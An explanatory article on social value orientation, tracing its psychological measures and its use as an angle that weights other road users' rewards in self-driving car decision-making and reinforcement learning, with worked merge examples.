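# Social value orientation as a setting for how self-driving cars weigh other road users

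## What social value orientation is and why driving raises it

Social value orientation (SVO) is a measure from social psychology of how much weight a person gives to someone else's outcome compared with their own. Psychologists often express it as an angle, with ranges named altruistic, prosocial, individualistic and competitive. Since 2019, engineers have used the angle for self-driving cars, to predict how a human driver will behave and to set how considerate the car should be.

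When a car comes down a slip road alongside another in the nearside lane of a busy motorway, the driver on the motorway can ease off and open a gap, or hold speed and leave the merging driver to find a space further back. In an invented example, easing off delays the motorway driver by 2 seconds and saves the merging driver 10. A driver who counts only their own time holds speed. But people who drive on motorways also have to join them. Over one turn in each position, a driver saves 8 seconds if everyone eases off, compared with if nobody does. A lone refuser among courteous drivers saves the full 10. Refusing is therefore the better choice for each driver whatever the others do, but all of them are worse off if everyone refuses than if everyone eases off.

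Psychologists call a situation like this a social dilemma. *Value Orientation and Conformity* (Liebrand, Wilke and colleagues, 1986) gives two definitions. Under the stricter one, each person has a choice that is best for them in all circumstances, but if everyone makes that choice, they all get a result they like less than the alternative. The invented merge fits this definition, as does the Prisoner's Dilemma. The looser definition requires only that the selfish choice be best for the person making it in some circumstances and harm the others. Many real merges fit only the looser definition. When the slip road is about to end and the merging driver will not stop, holding speed means a collision, so refusing to give way benefits a driver only if the other driver gives way. Game theorists call this structure Chicken, and Liebrand had matched it to congestion in earlier work.

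Human drivers do open gaps for each other, though, and Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) start from that observation in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*. They argue that if every driver were purely selfish, congestion would rise and drivers as a group would do worse. They conclude that driving is a sequence of social dilemmas, and that a model that allows for differences in selfishness should predict drivers' behavior better than one that assumes everyone is selfish.

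### From games to a circle

Someone who refuses to cooperate in a dilemma game may be selfish or may just expect the other player to cheat, so the choice alone is weak evidence of motive. In 1968 David Messick and Charles McClintock removed the second possibility with the decomposed game, in which one person picks between fixed splits of money and the other has no move. *Wherefore art thou competitors?* (Liu, Stivers and colleagues, 2024) credits that early work with three of the orientations still in use. Prosocial people want a high joint outcome and small differences, individualists want a high outcome for themselves, and competitors want to come out ahead of the other person. The usual fourth orientation is altruism, the wish to maximise the other's outcome, although experimenters hardly ever observe it in games between strangers.

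Griesinger and Livingston (1973), in *Toward a Model of Interpersonal Motivation in Experimental Games*, represented each split of money as a point on a graph, with the chooser's own money on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis. A person's orientation is a direction on this graph, and the person prefers whichever point lies further along it. At 0° only the chooser's own money counts, at 45° a dollar for either person counts the same, and at 90° only the other person's money counts. At −45° a dollar for the other person is as bad as losing a dollar oneself. All the earlier categories became particular values of one parameter, the relative weight on the two outcomes.

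Wim Liebrand built a test on this picture in 1984, and he and McClintock published a computerised version, the ring measure, in 1988. The respondent makes 24 choices, each between two neighbouring points on a circle. In a sample item from *Ring Measure of Social Values*, an online description of the test, the first option gives the respondent $14.50 and costs the other person $3.90, while the second gives the respondent $13.00 and costs the other person $7.00. The first option leaves both people with more money, so only a competitor chooses the second, giving up $1.50 to widen the gap from $18.40 to $20.00.

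To score the test, the experimenter totals the money the respondent chose for themselves and, separately, the money they chose for the other person. Those two totals define an arrow from the centre of the circle. The arrow's angle is the respondent's orientation, and its length shows how consistent the choices were, because contradictory choices cancel out.

Liebrand and other co-authors had already used a 32-choice variant in the 1986 experiment. They classified 126 Dutch students as cooperators or defectors, dividing the two at 22.5°, halfway between individualistic and prosocial. The students then played one of three kinds of dilemma game in groups of eight. The defectors made more selfish choices, as Liebrand and colleagues had predicted, so the preferences students showed when splitting money on their own carried over to games against others.

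### The slider measure

Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, found that only 55% of their respondents gave internally consistent answers to the ring, compared with 98% for the slider measure they proposed to replace it. Driving papers often cite the slider measure.

The slider measure has six main items, one for each pair of four fixed splits between the respondent and another person. With the respondent's amount first, the splits are 50/100 (altruistic), 85/85 (prosocial), 100/50 (individualistic) and 85/15 (competitive). Each item is a line between two of these splits, and the respondent marks the point they like best. On the line from 100/50 to 50/100, the respondent gives up one unit for every unit the other person gains. On the line from 85/85 to 85/15, the respondent gets 85 at every point, so they can give the other person more without giving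 up anything.

The experimenter averages what the respondent took across the six items, averages what they left for the other, and computes

SVO angle = arctan [ (average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50) ]

The subtraction is needed because the four splits lie on a circle centred on 50/50 rather than zero. Murphy and colleagues then calculated what a perfectly consistent respondent of each type would score, and set the category limits halfway between the scores of neighbouring types.

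| Orientation | Score of a consistent respondent | Slider category | Usual angle in driving papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 61.39° | above 57.15° | 90° |
| Prosocial | 37.09° to 52.91° | 22.45° to 57.15° | 45° |
| Individualistic | −7.82° to 7.82° | −12.04° to 22.45° | 0° |
| Competitive | −16.26° | below −12.04° | −45° |

Two of the types have a range of scores because people of those types have no preference among the options on one item. An individualist, for instance, has no reason to prefer one point over another on the line where their own amount stays at 85.

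The slider gives more repeatable results than the ring. When the same people took each test twice, their slider angles correlated at 0.915 after one week, and their ring angles at 0.599 after two weeks. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, an independent check on 88 students over a longer interval, also found the slider the most repeatable of the three main tests. However, it found that the slider sorts random answers into the categories unevenly.

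A prosocial score can come from a wish for the largest combined payoff or a wish for equal shares. Nine optional items distinguish the two motives. Among 79 consistently prosocial respondents, Murphy and colleagues found that 54% were closer to wanting equal shares and 45% were closer to wanting the largest combined payoff.

### Why a test score is not a weight

The second and last columns of the table disagree, which matters when applying psychological results to self-driving cars. Driving papers use the angle φ to weight one's own reward by cos φ and the other person's by sin φ. At −45° the two weights are equal and opposite, so a driver with that angle would give up one unit of reward to make the other person lose anything more than one. The most competitive respondent possible scores only −16.26° on the slider. Read as weights, that score would describe a much less competitive person,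 who gives up one unit only if the other person loses more than about 3.4.

The gap comes from the limited choices on each line. The competitive split, 85/15, is available on only three of the six lines. On the others, the best option for a competitor is 85/85 on one line and 100/50 on two. The six choices average 90 for self and 38.3 for the other. Subtracting 50 from each gives 40 and −11.7, and arctan(−11.7/40) is −16.26°. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of items squeezes the scores towards one side of the circle, but maintain that this does not harm the test's validity.

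That seems right for ranking people, but the score fails as an estimate of φ. Someone who maximised a weighted sum would choose one end of every line, except where there was a tie. Given the end points, any φ from about −23° down to −90° leads to the same six choices and the same score of −16.26°. Individualists' scores have a similar problem. The most frequent score in the 2011 sample was 7.82°, which pure individualists get by being generous on the one line where generosity doesn't reduce their own payoff. If a car's reward used 7.82°, the other driver's interests would count for nearly 14% as much as the car's own, and the car would make small sacrifices that a person with that score may never make.

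### How common each orientation is

Schwarting and colleagues cite psychological studies finding that roughly 50% of people are prosocial and 40% individualistic. A much larger data set supports those figures. Liu and colleagues analysed 8,021 people, mostly students, from 31 countries and regions. Using the slider, they classified 55.8% as prosocial, 41.6% as individualistic and 2.7% as competitive.

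The same people also took an older test, the triple dominance measure. It consists of nine choices among three splits, such as 480/480, 540/280 and 480/80, and classifies only people who pick the same type at least six times. Of those classified, 53.9% were prosocial, 32.4% individualistic and 13.7% competitive. Both tests therefore put the prosocial share at about half, but the competitive share was about five times as high as the slider's 2.7%. Liu and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the slider's items, because competitors and individualists would choose differently on only two of the six lines. The slider's figure may therefore be too low for simulations that need a realistic share of aggressive drivers.

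Splitting money with an anonymous stranger also differs from meeting one on a slip road. Even in the laboratory, the score predicts behaviour only modestly. Murphy and colleagues had 100 people take the slider test and then play a single Prisoner's Dilemma for money. The angle correlated with cooperation at 0.239, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in choices. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) reports a link in the same direction from an earlier experiment, in which two people took turns choosing either to take the larger share of a growing pot or to pass.

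### Policy, reward and the way into driving research

A car has no preferences for psychologists to measure, so engineers have to specify some. The car's policy is the rule that turns what it observes, such as its speed and the positions of its neighbours, into an action such as braking. In much of the work on SVO and driving, the policy is a neural network. The reward is a number that scores how well things are going at each moment, and it might combine delay, comfort, the distance to other cars and progress towards the destination. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The policy controls a car in a simulator, usually badly at first, and an algorithm adjusts it so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The algorithm considers the reward collected over time, since braking now can increase the reward several seconds later. The engineer has to choose whose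 reward to use, because the training procedure doesn't determine it. If the engineer scores only the car's own progress, the car treats the merging driver as an obstacle. Adding the merging driver's reward to the score gives the car a reason to open the gap.

SVO can express how much of the other driver's reward to add. It reached a wide audience in driving research through the 2019 study by Schwarting and colleagues, which Paul Van Lange, one of the psychologists behind the triple dominance measure, edited for the journal *PNAS*. The study cites both the ring and the slider for its four types but places those types at the ring's angles, with competitive drivers near −45°. SVO appealed to engineers because a single variable could represent a range of driving styles. An observer can estimate that variable from the way a human drives, which gives an inferred angle, and an engineer can write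 it into the reward of the car's own policy as a set angle.

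## How the angle changes a driving decision

To compare a driver's options, Schwarting and colleagues score each one by how well it turns out for the driver and by how well it turns out for the other road user, and then mix the two scores. For two drivers the mixture is

U = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward

where φ is the SVO angle and U is the option's utility. The driver picks the option with the highest utility.

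In the earlier slip-road example, easing off delays the motorway driver by 2 seconds and saves the merging driver 10. If each second counts as one unit of reward, easing off has a utility of −2 cos φ + 10 sin φ, while holding speed has a utility of 0. Easing off has the higher utility when 10 sin φ exceeds 2 cos φ, which means that tan φ exceeds 0.2 and the angle is above 11.3°.

The tangent of the angle, tan φ, is the most reward the driver will give up for the other driver to gain one unit. It is 0 at 0°, 1 at 45° and about 5.7 at 80°. Below 0° the tangent is negative, and its size is the most reward the driver will give up to make the other driver lose one unit.

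This reading works only when cos φ is positive, which means angles between −90° and 90°. Outside that range, drivers would want less reward for themselves. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, apply the same kind of mixture to simulated traffic and use only this half of the circle, which they consider the meaningful half. Some papers measure angles from 0° to 360° instead. In *SocialTraj* (2025), a method for predicting where vehicles will go, competitive drivers have angles above 270°, equivalent to angles between −90° and 0°.

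### What each style maximises

An individualistic driver, at 0°, maximises their own reward, and an altruistic driver, at 90°, maximises the other's.

At 45° both weights are about 0.71, and the formula becomes U = 0.71 × (own reward + other's reward). Because the 0.71 scales every option's score equally, it doesn't change their ranking, and a prosocial driver picks the option with the largest combined reward. The formula therefore represents prosocial people who want the largest combined reward, but not those who want equal shares.

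At −45° the weights are 0.71 and −0.71, so U = 0.71 × (own reward − other's reward). A competitive driver picks the option where their reward exceeds the other driver's by the most, or falls short by the least.

Below −45° the two weights add up to less than zero, and the driver would turn down a change that gave both drivers one more unit of reward. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), which models congestion at bottlenecks, restricts vehicles to angles where cos φ + sin φ is positive, which rules out −45° and everything below it. The second score in that model is a vehicle's effect on total delay, not one other driver's reward. At −90°, which Peng and colleagues call sadistic, the driver's own reward has no weight and only the other driver's loss counts.

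Researchers don't always use the same name for the same angle. In *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) train cars to make room for a merging vehicle. They call their 45° cars altruistic, although the usual term in the literature is prosocial.

### A merge with four options

Suppose a driver in the main lane sees a car coming down the slip road and has four options. The rewards here are invented.

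- Block: speed up to close the gap. This costs the main-lane driver 1 unit in fuel and comfort, and the merging driver, who has to brake hard, loses 8.
- Keep speed: the main-lane driver loses nothing and the merging driver loses 6.
- Yield: ease off and open a gap. The main-lane driver loses 2 and the merging driver loses nothing.
- Stop: leave a very large gap. The main-lane driver loses 7 and the merging driver gains 1.

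The list runs from worst to best for the merging driver, and a main-lane driver moves down it as their angle rises. Blocking instead of keeping speed means giving up 1 unit so that the other driver loses 2, which is worthwhile only if tan φ is below −1/2, or φ below −26.6°. Yielding instead of keeping speed means giving up 2 units so that the other driver gains 6, which requires tan φ above 1/3, or φ above 18.4°. Stopping instead of yielding means giving up another 5 units so that the other driver gains 1 more, which requires tan φ above 5, or φ above 78.7°.

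The table gives the utility of each option at the four conventional angles, with the driver's choice in bold.

| Option | (own, other's) reward | −45° | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | (−1, −8) | **4.95** | −1 | −6.36 | −8 |
| Keep speed | (0, −6) | 4.24 | **0** | −4.24 | −6 |
| Yield | (−2, 0) | −1.41 | −2 | **−1.41** | 0 |
| Stop | (−7, +1) | −5.66 | −7 | −4.24 | **1** |

At 45°, stopping and keeping speed score the same, because each leaves the two drivers 6 units worse off in total. An altruistic driver still stops, because they give no weight to the 7 units they lose by doing so.

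Utilities are comparable only within a column, because each column weights the rewards differently. The competitive driver's 4.95 doesn't mean that they had a better trip than the prosocial driver with −1.41. The switching angles depend on the reward values used here, and would change if the engineer measured one driver's delay in different units or added a large penalty for a collision.

### Why behaviour jumps or stays the same

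In this merge, a main-lane driver yields at both 20° and 75°. But between 18° and 19°, the driver switches from keeping speed to yielding, which raises the merging driver's reward from −6 to 0. The main-lane driver's utility hardly changes at that point, because the two options are almost equally good for them.

An engineer who tested cars at 20° and 75° in this merge would find no difference and might conclude that the angle has little effect. Testing them at 15° and 20° would show a large difference.

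Some compromises would not be chosen at any angle. Suppose the driver can ease off slightly, with rewards of (−1, −3.5). Compared with keeping speed, the driver loses 1 unit and the merging driver gains 2.5, so the driver prefers easing off only if tan φ is above 0.4. If the driver yielded instead, they would lose 1 more unit and the merging driver would gain another 3.5, so the driver prefers easing off to yielding only if tan φ is below 0.29. No angle meets both conditions. If easing off slightly left the merging driver at −2 instead of −3.5, drivers with angles between 14.0° and 26.6° would choose it.

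On Griesinger and Livingston's graph, only options at the outer corners can lie furthest in the direction of a driver's angle. The option at (−1, −3.5) is not an outer corner because it lies inside the straight line between keeping speed and yielding. Real drivers can brake by any amount. If each extra bit of braking helps the merging driver less than the one before, the options form a curve that bulges outward with no corners, and the chosen amount of braking changes smoothly with the angle.

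### The same ranking on a different scale

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) replace the angle with four fixed pairs of weights in *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network*. They model the human drivers around a motorway entrance so that an automated car can merge before the slip road ends. The weights on a driver's own reward and the other's reward are (0, 1) for altruistic drivers, (½, ½) for prosocial, (1, 0) for egoistic (individualistic), and (½, −½) for competitive.

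Dividing cos φ and sin φ by the sum of their absolute values gives these pairs. The ratio between the two weights stays the same, so each type of driver ranks the options in the same order as under the angle formula. But the prosocial and competitive utilities are 71% of what the angle formula gives, while the other two don't change.

The shrinkage has no effect on a driver who always takes the best option. But Li and colleagues also need a less predictable driver, so they give each possible trajectory a probability proportional to exp(U), with U added up over the next few seconds. The more one option's utility exceeds another's, the more often the driver picks it. In the invented merge, a driver with the 45° weights yields 89% of the time under this rule. A driver with weights of (½, ½) yields 77% of the time, and so does something else about twice as often, even though both drivers give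 the other driver's reward the same weight relative to their own. Schwarting and colleagues use a rule of the same exponential form to learn rewards from human driving, so the scale of the weights also affects how much randomness a model attributes to people.

The same thing happens in reinforcement learning when the algorithm includes an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how unpredictable a policy's choices are: it is zero when the policy always takes the same action in a given situation and highest when all actions are equally likely. In *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), a widely used algorithm of this kind, the policy maximises

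expected reward + α × entropy

added up over time. The bonus keeps the policy trying alternatives during training. The number α, known as the temperature, sets how much the bonus counts, and with a small α the objective is close to ordinary reward maximisation, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. For a single decision, the best policy gives each option a probability proportional to exp(U/α), which is the rule Li and colleagues use with α equal to 1. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving the temperature.

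If an action improves both drivers' rewards by one unit, utility rises by 1 for the individualistic car (0°) and by 1.41 for the prosocial car (45°), because the weights cos φ and sin φ have a larger sum at 45°. At the same temperature, the entropy bonus then has less influence on the prosocial car's training, and its policy will tend to be less random. The size of the effect depends on how closely the two rewards move together. If they vary independently and by similar amounts, the utility varies by the same amount at every angle, because cos² φ + sin² φ is always 1.

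Haarnoja and colleagues tested the effect of reward scale on a simulated walking robot. With small rewards, the policy chose actions almost at random and failed to use what it had learned. With large rewards, it learned quickly at first, but then became nearly deterministic and settled on a poor way of moving because it had stopped exploring. A factor of 1.41 may be too small to cause either failure, but it does mean that when a 45° car outperforms a 0° car, some of the difference may come from the amount of exploration rather than from consideration for others.

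An engineer can remove much of this problem by dividing the weights by the sum of their sizes, which gives the pairs Li and colleagues use, or by tuning the temperature separately for each angle. Newer algorithms often tune it automatically. *SACn* (2025) says that engineers set the temperature by hand in the first version of soft actor-critic, while a later version calculates it from a minimum entropy. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) describes automatic temperature control as a key advance in the latest methods. An algorithm that holds entropy at a fixed level can offset a uniform change in the scale of the reward by changing α in proportion.

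The scale of the weights can matter even without an entropy bonus. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,200 drivers choosing routes through a small Hungarian town and replaced about a third of them with automated cars. They chose weights with an "absolute sum equal to 1" for every style so that the training algorithm would adjust each network by comparable amounts. But the competitive cars' weights, 2 on their own travel time and −1 on that of human drivers, add up to 1 only because the signs differ. A one-minute change in a competitive car's own travel time changes its reward twice as much as the same change would for a selfish car. The weights are also less competitive than the conventional setting, since they correspond to an angle of −26.6° rather than −45°.

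### Competitive and assertive driving

Only some of the driving people call aggressive requires a negative weight on others. In the invented merge, an individualistic driver keeps speed and makes the merging driver lose 6 units, without wishing them harm. Blocking does require a negative weight, because the driver gives up 1 unit to make the merging driver lose 2 more. SocialTraj makes the same distinction, associating 0° with aggressive lane-keeping and competitive angles with blocking.

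Blocking is evidence of a competitive orientation only if it lowers the driver's own reward. If closing the gap saved the main-lane driver time, making their reward +1 instead of −1, an individualist would block too.

A driver can also be assertive while caring about others. Suppose someone with an angle of 30° is late for work, and every loss to themselves counts double. Yielding now loses them 4 units of reward and gains the other driver 6, so they would yield only if their angle were above 33.7°. They keep their speed, although they give the other driver's reward 58% as much weight as their own. Doubling a driver's own reward has the same effect as halving tan φ, so this person drives like an unhurried driver at 16.1°. However rushed they are, tan φ stays positive, so they never accept a loss to make someone else worse off.

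Li and colleagues allow for this difference by giving each driver a second set of weights, on keeping a safe distance, making progress and avoiding effort. An egoistic driver who cares only about effort will hold lane and speed and ignore the merging car. Traffic engineers had separated the two ideas well before SVO reached driving research. Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, describe a rule called MOBIL, under which a driver changes lane if

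own gain + p × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

The gains are changes in acceleration, and the followers are the drivers behind in the new lane and the old one. The politeness factor, p, corresponds to tan φ. Separate settings control how strongly the driver accelerates and how closely they follow the car ahead, so a driver can tailgate and still have a positive p. A rule forbids any lane change that would force the new follower to brake harder than a fixed limit, whatever p is.

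*Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* gives an example of assertiveness that relies on another driver's politeness. A "pushy" driver comes up behind a slower one, who moves over to let them pass. In the formula, the slower driver counts the pushy driver's gain from the lane change, which is larger when the pushy driver wants to go much faster.

Researchers interpret negative values of p in different ways. *Collective behavior and emergent risks* (2017) calls such drivers malicious because they deliberately make the drivers behind them brake. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) says that negative values induce aggressiveness, which could also describe following too closely. *Exploratory Study in Calibrating the Politeness Factor of MOBIL* (Taguiam, Pacson and Palmiano, 2019) estimated p for drivers in the Philippines and found that a negative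 value didn't always mean ill intent. The drivers it labelled "thwart" were making mandatory lane changes. Their values were probably negative because the formula counts only acceleration as a gain, so a driver who accepts a slower lane to reach an exit appears to gain nothing from inconveniencing others. Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers around them. Some of that difference may have a similar cause, since merging drivers have to change lanes before their own lane ends.

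Calculating the angle can also miss competitive driving. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) calculates each player's angle from two rewards that are always positive, so every angle falls between 0° and 90°. The paper attributes the absence of competitive values to the task, which gives players no reason to reduce the other's reward for their own benefit. But a competitive person will reduce the other's reward even when doing so lowers their own, and this calculation couldn't have produced a negative angle for anyone who did.

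*SocialDriveGen* (2025), a method for generating traffic scenarios, argues that a single orientation value confuses purely selfish drivers with reckless ones, who care little about anyone, including themselves. In the formula, weights of (1, 0) and (0.1, 0) both give an angle of 0°, because the angle depends only on the ratio of the two weights. An engineer who wants a car to merge decisively can let it accept shorter gaps or increase the penalty for its own delay, without setting the angle below zero.

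## Deciding whose interests count and in what units

The mixture formula uses two numbers for every option, one for the car and one for the other road user. The invented merge example supplied those numbers. For a real car, an engineer has to decide which road users to include, which events count as good or bad for them, and how large a number to give each event. These decisions can change how the car drives as much as the angle does.

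### What goes into a reward

Most driving rewards are sums of several terms. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of work in the CARLA simulator, lists terms for safety, reaching the goal, comfort and obeying traffic rules. Some terms apply at every moment, such as penalties for jerky steering or following too closely, while others apply once, such as a penalty for a crash.

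The sizes of the reward and penalty terms can produce different driving styles even without SVO. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) give simulated cars a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint they reach. The penalty for hitting another vehicle is up to 1 + 0.1v, where v is the speed in metres per second, so a car that crashes at 20 m/s loses up to 3, the reward for 12 waypoints. The penalty is up to 1 for running a red light and up to 0.01 for each time step of hard braking or swerving. Sisask et al. draw most of the coefficients at random to create diverse drivers. A car that draws a collision coefficient of 0.1 loses only 0.3 in the same crash, little more than the reward for one waypoint, so it has much less reason to be careful.

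A reward treated as the car's own can already account for other people's interests. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), the car loses 10 points for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, although hitting a pedestrian would damage the car less. If an engineer used this as the car's own reward in the mixture and set the social value orientation angle to 0°, the car would count as individualistic but still take extra care around pedestrians.

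A car that adds squared penalties across drivers has a reason to spread a delay over several people instead of imposing it on one. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises each vehicle by the square of the difference between its speed and a desired 15 m/s. Slowing one car to 5 m/s below that speed adds a penalty of 25, while slowing five cars to 1 m/s below it adds 5 in total. Without squaring, the total would be 5 in both cases.

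### What a car can know about another's interests

A car can measure its own speed and progress but not how comfortable or hurried another driver is. Engineers therefore build that driver's reward from visible motion and from assumptions about what people want.

*RACE-SM* (2024), which trains a car to join a motorway, assumes that the drivers ahead of and behind the car want it to choose a large gap, enter near the middle and travel no slower than the vehicle behind. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (Crosato, Shum and colleagues, 2022) trains a car to deal with one pedestrian at the roadside. The pedestrian's reward is proportional to how fast they walk towards the far side, and it counts only if they cross in front of the car. It shrinks towards zero as the car gets close, because a car that stops right beside someone may make them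 feel unsafe. A pedestrian who would rather let the car pass gets no reward for waiting, so the pedestrian's reward does not train the car to respect that preference.

Seeing how another driver moves doesn't reveal how much that motion matters to them. *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) gives each driver personal weights on three objectives. Drivers can't see each other's weights, so the model uses a weight of one third on each objective when one driver considers another. Other drivers therefore treat someone late for work and someone out for a pleasant drive as having the same interests.

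Reinforcement learning removes part of the difficulty, because the other road user's reward is needed only during training, when a simulator can supply facts that a car on the road couldn't observe. The policy that Crosato and colleagues train receives five numbers, which are the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position and velocity in two dimensions. The simulator also stores whether the pedestrian wants to cross. But designers decide what simulated pedestrians want, and a mistake about real pedestrians would carry over into the trained policy.

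### Adding up several road users

A car on a busy motorway affects more than one other driver, and researchers differ on how many to include. *Socially Compliant Control of Autonomous Vehicles with Application to Eco-Driving* (2024) counts only the vehicle behind. Li and colleagues average the rewards of all adjacent vehicles. Toghi and colleagues, in their paper on altruistic manoeuvre planning, add up the rewards of every vehicle the car observes.

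Adding makes the angle depend on the traffic. If an action changes the reward of each of n neighbours by the same amount, the utility is

U = cos φ × own reward + n sin φ × one neighbour's reward

If a car with angle φ adds up the rewards of its n neighbours, it will give up as much as n tan φ of its own reward so that each of them gains one unit. It therefore acts like a car with a single neighbour and an angle whose tangent is n tan φ. For a car set to 45°, that angle is 76° with four neighbours and 84° with nine, so the car drives more like an altruist as traffic gets heavier.

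That isn't necessarily a mistake, because four people who each lose two seconds lose four times as much in total as one person who loses two seconds. At 45°, the sum gives everyone the same weight, including the person in the car. Peng and colleagues object that cars trained to maximise the group's total will sacrifice themselves for the group, which self-interested drivers wouldn't be expected to do. That is a good objection for their purpose, which was to simulate realistic traffic, but it is weaker if the aim is to reduce total delay.

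Peng and colleagues instead use the mean reward of the vehicles within 10 metres. When all the neighbours gain equally, the mean equals what one of them gains, so a car set to 45° gives that gain the same weight as its own reward, however many neighbours there are. When only one neighbour gains, the mean divides that gain by the number of neighbours, so it counts for less when more vehicles are nearby.

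Suppose a car gives up 2 units of reward by yielding, as in the invented merge, and each neighbour who benefits gains 6. The table gives the angle above which the car yields. In the last column, each neighbour's reward is weighted in inverse proportion to distance, with the nearest neighbour's counted in full. The four neighbours are 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres away.

| Neighbours | Sum | Mean | Distance weights |
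|---|---|---|---|
| One, who gains | 18.4° | 18.4° | 18.4° |
| Four, only the nearest gains | 18.4° | 53.1° | 18.4° |
| Four, only the farthest gains | 18.4° | 53.1° | 53.1° |
| Four, all gain | 4.8° | 18.4° | 9.1° |

A car set to 45° that averages other drivers' rewards yields to a lone merging driver but not to the same driver when three unaffected cars are nearby. That is hard to defend as a rule for courtesy. Summing the rewards avoids this problem, and so does giving nearer drivers more weight if the driver who needs help is the nearest.

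Distance is only a rough guide to who needs help. A driver 40 metres away who is about to run out of slip road has more at stake than one cruising alongside. *Human-like Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection using Social Value Orientation* (2023) uses a more relevant distance, from the other vehicle to the point where the two paths conflict, and gives the part of the reward that depends on SVO more weight as that distance shrinks.

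Weights that depend on position let a car raise its score without helping anyone. Suppose another vehicle is travelling at a steady speed, its reward is that speed, and the car weights this reward in inverse proportion to the distance between them. The car can double the credit it receives by halving the distance, although the other driver gains nothing and may feel crowded. If the score instead uses the mean reward of nearby vehicles, a car can raise it by staying close to fast vehicles and leaving slow ones behind. An engineer can prevent this by fixing the weights at the start of a manoeuvre, or by counting only the change in others' rewards that the car's action causes.

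Some definitions count the car among the "others". *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* uses sin φ to weight a vehicle's effect on total delay. If that total includes the vehicle's own delay, a vehicle at 45° counts its own delay twice and everyone else's once, which is equivalent to 26.6° in a formula that keeps them separate. Peng and colleagues' formula, read literally, also includes the car in its own neighbourhood, since a car is always within 10 metres of itself. At 45° with one neighbour, the car's own reward would then count three times as much as the neighbour's, which is equivalent to 18.4°.

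Including everyone on the road causes a different problem. When Peng and colleagues trained cars to maximise the average reward of all active vehicles, none of the cars reached its destination in any of the five test environments. Peng and colleagues suggest that one car affects the average so little that the algorithm can't work out which of the car's actions helped.

### Separating automated cars from human drivers

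Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, divide the other road users into two groups. They call a car's concern for human drivers "sympathy" and its concern for other automated cars "cooperation". A second angle, θ, divides the weight between them:

reward = cos φ × own + sin φ × (sin θ × automated cars' + cos θ × human drivers')

At θ = 0° only human drivers count, and at 90° only automated cars do. Toghi and colleagues separate the two groups because automated cars with the same angle will treat each other the same way, whereas human drivers vary and may not reciprocate. This also lets them test concern for each group on its own.

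The second angle, θ, changes how much weight the first angle gives to human drivers. With both angles at 45°, the weights are 0.71 on the car's own reward, 0.5 on human drivers and 0.5 on other automated cars. The car will give up at most 0.71 units of its own reward for a human driver to gain one unit, the same as a car set to 35.3° under the basic formula. If the first angle stays at 45°, the car treats human drivers as a 45° car would under the basic formula only when θ is 0°, and it then gives no weight to other automated cars.

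Toghi and colleagues set θ to 45° when automated and human-driven vehicles both count. They argue that this is fair because both kinds of vehicle carry people or goods. Whether it is fair depends on how the car combines the rewards within each group. If it adds them up, every other vehicle has the same weight. If it took the mean instead, then with the 4 automated and 20 human-driven cars listed among their simulation settings, each of the three other automated cars would count nearly seven times as much as each human-driven one.

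Their reward also has distance weights, but the formula for them covers only human drivers. It divides a human driver's reward, such as their speed, by η d^ψ, where d is the distance to the driver and η and ψ are constants. Unless automated cars' rewards have a similar divisor, a human driver counts for less than an automated car whenever η d^ψ is above 1, even with θ at 45°.

Finally, the others' part of the reward includes a bonus of ½ when the merging vehicle gets onto the motorway. Toghi and colleagues report that this bonus has about ten times as much influence as the other terms and dominates the training. Their cars therefore learn mainly to help one vehicle merge, and only slightly to balance everyone's time. Any delay to a driver stuck behind the car that makes room counts only through the smaller terms. The large bonus also makes the angle matter less. In a single decision with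 θ at 45°, if the bonus is ten times what a car loses by making room, the car makes room at any φ above about 8°.

### The same angle in different units

Suppose an engineer doubles all the merging driver's numbers in the invented merge and leaves the main-lane driver's alone. The switching angles move from −26.6°, 18.4° and 78.7° to −14.0°, 9.5° and 68.2°. In the same traffic and with the same angles as before, a driver at −20° now blocks instead of keeping speed, a driver at 15° yields instead of keeping speed, and a driver at 70° stops instead of yielding.

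Multiplying the other's reward by k has the same effect as multiplying tan φ by k. Designers can introduce such a multiplier without noticing, for example when the car's own reward includes fuel, comfort and delay while the other's includes only delay. *RACE-SM* describes 45° as weighting all parties evenly. In its formula, however, each extra metre per second of the car's own speed adds 1/13 to the car's reward, while each metre per second by which the car is slower than the vehicle behind subtracts 8/13 from the others' reward. The designers may have good reasons for that ratio, since forcing someone to brake is worse than travelling a little slowly, but whether 45° weights all parties evenly depends on the weights they chose.

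Cars set to the same angle in different papers may therefore drive differently. A car set to 45° that adds up the rewards of everyone it can see may be more considerate than a car set to 60° that counts only the driver behind it. To compare two papers, a reader would have to work out how much of its own time each car gives up to save another driver one second in the same situation.

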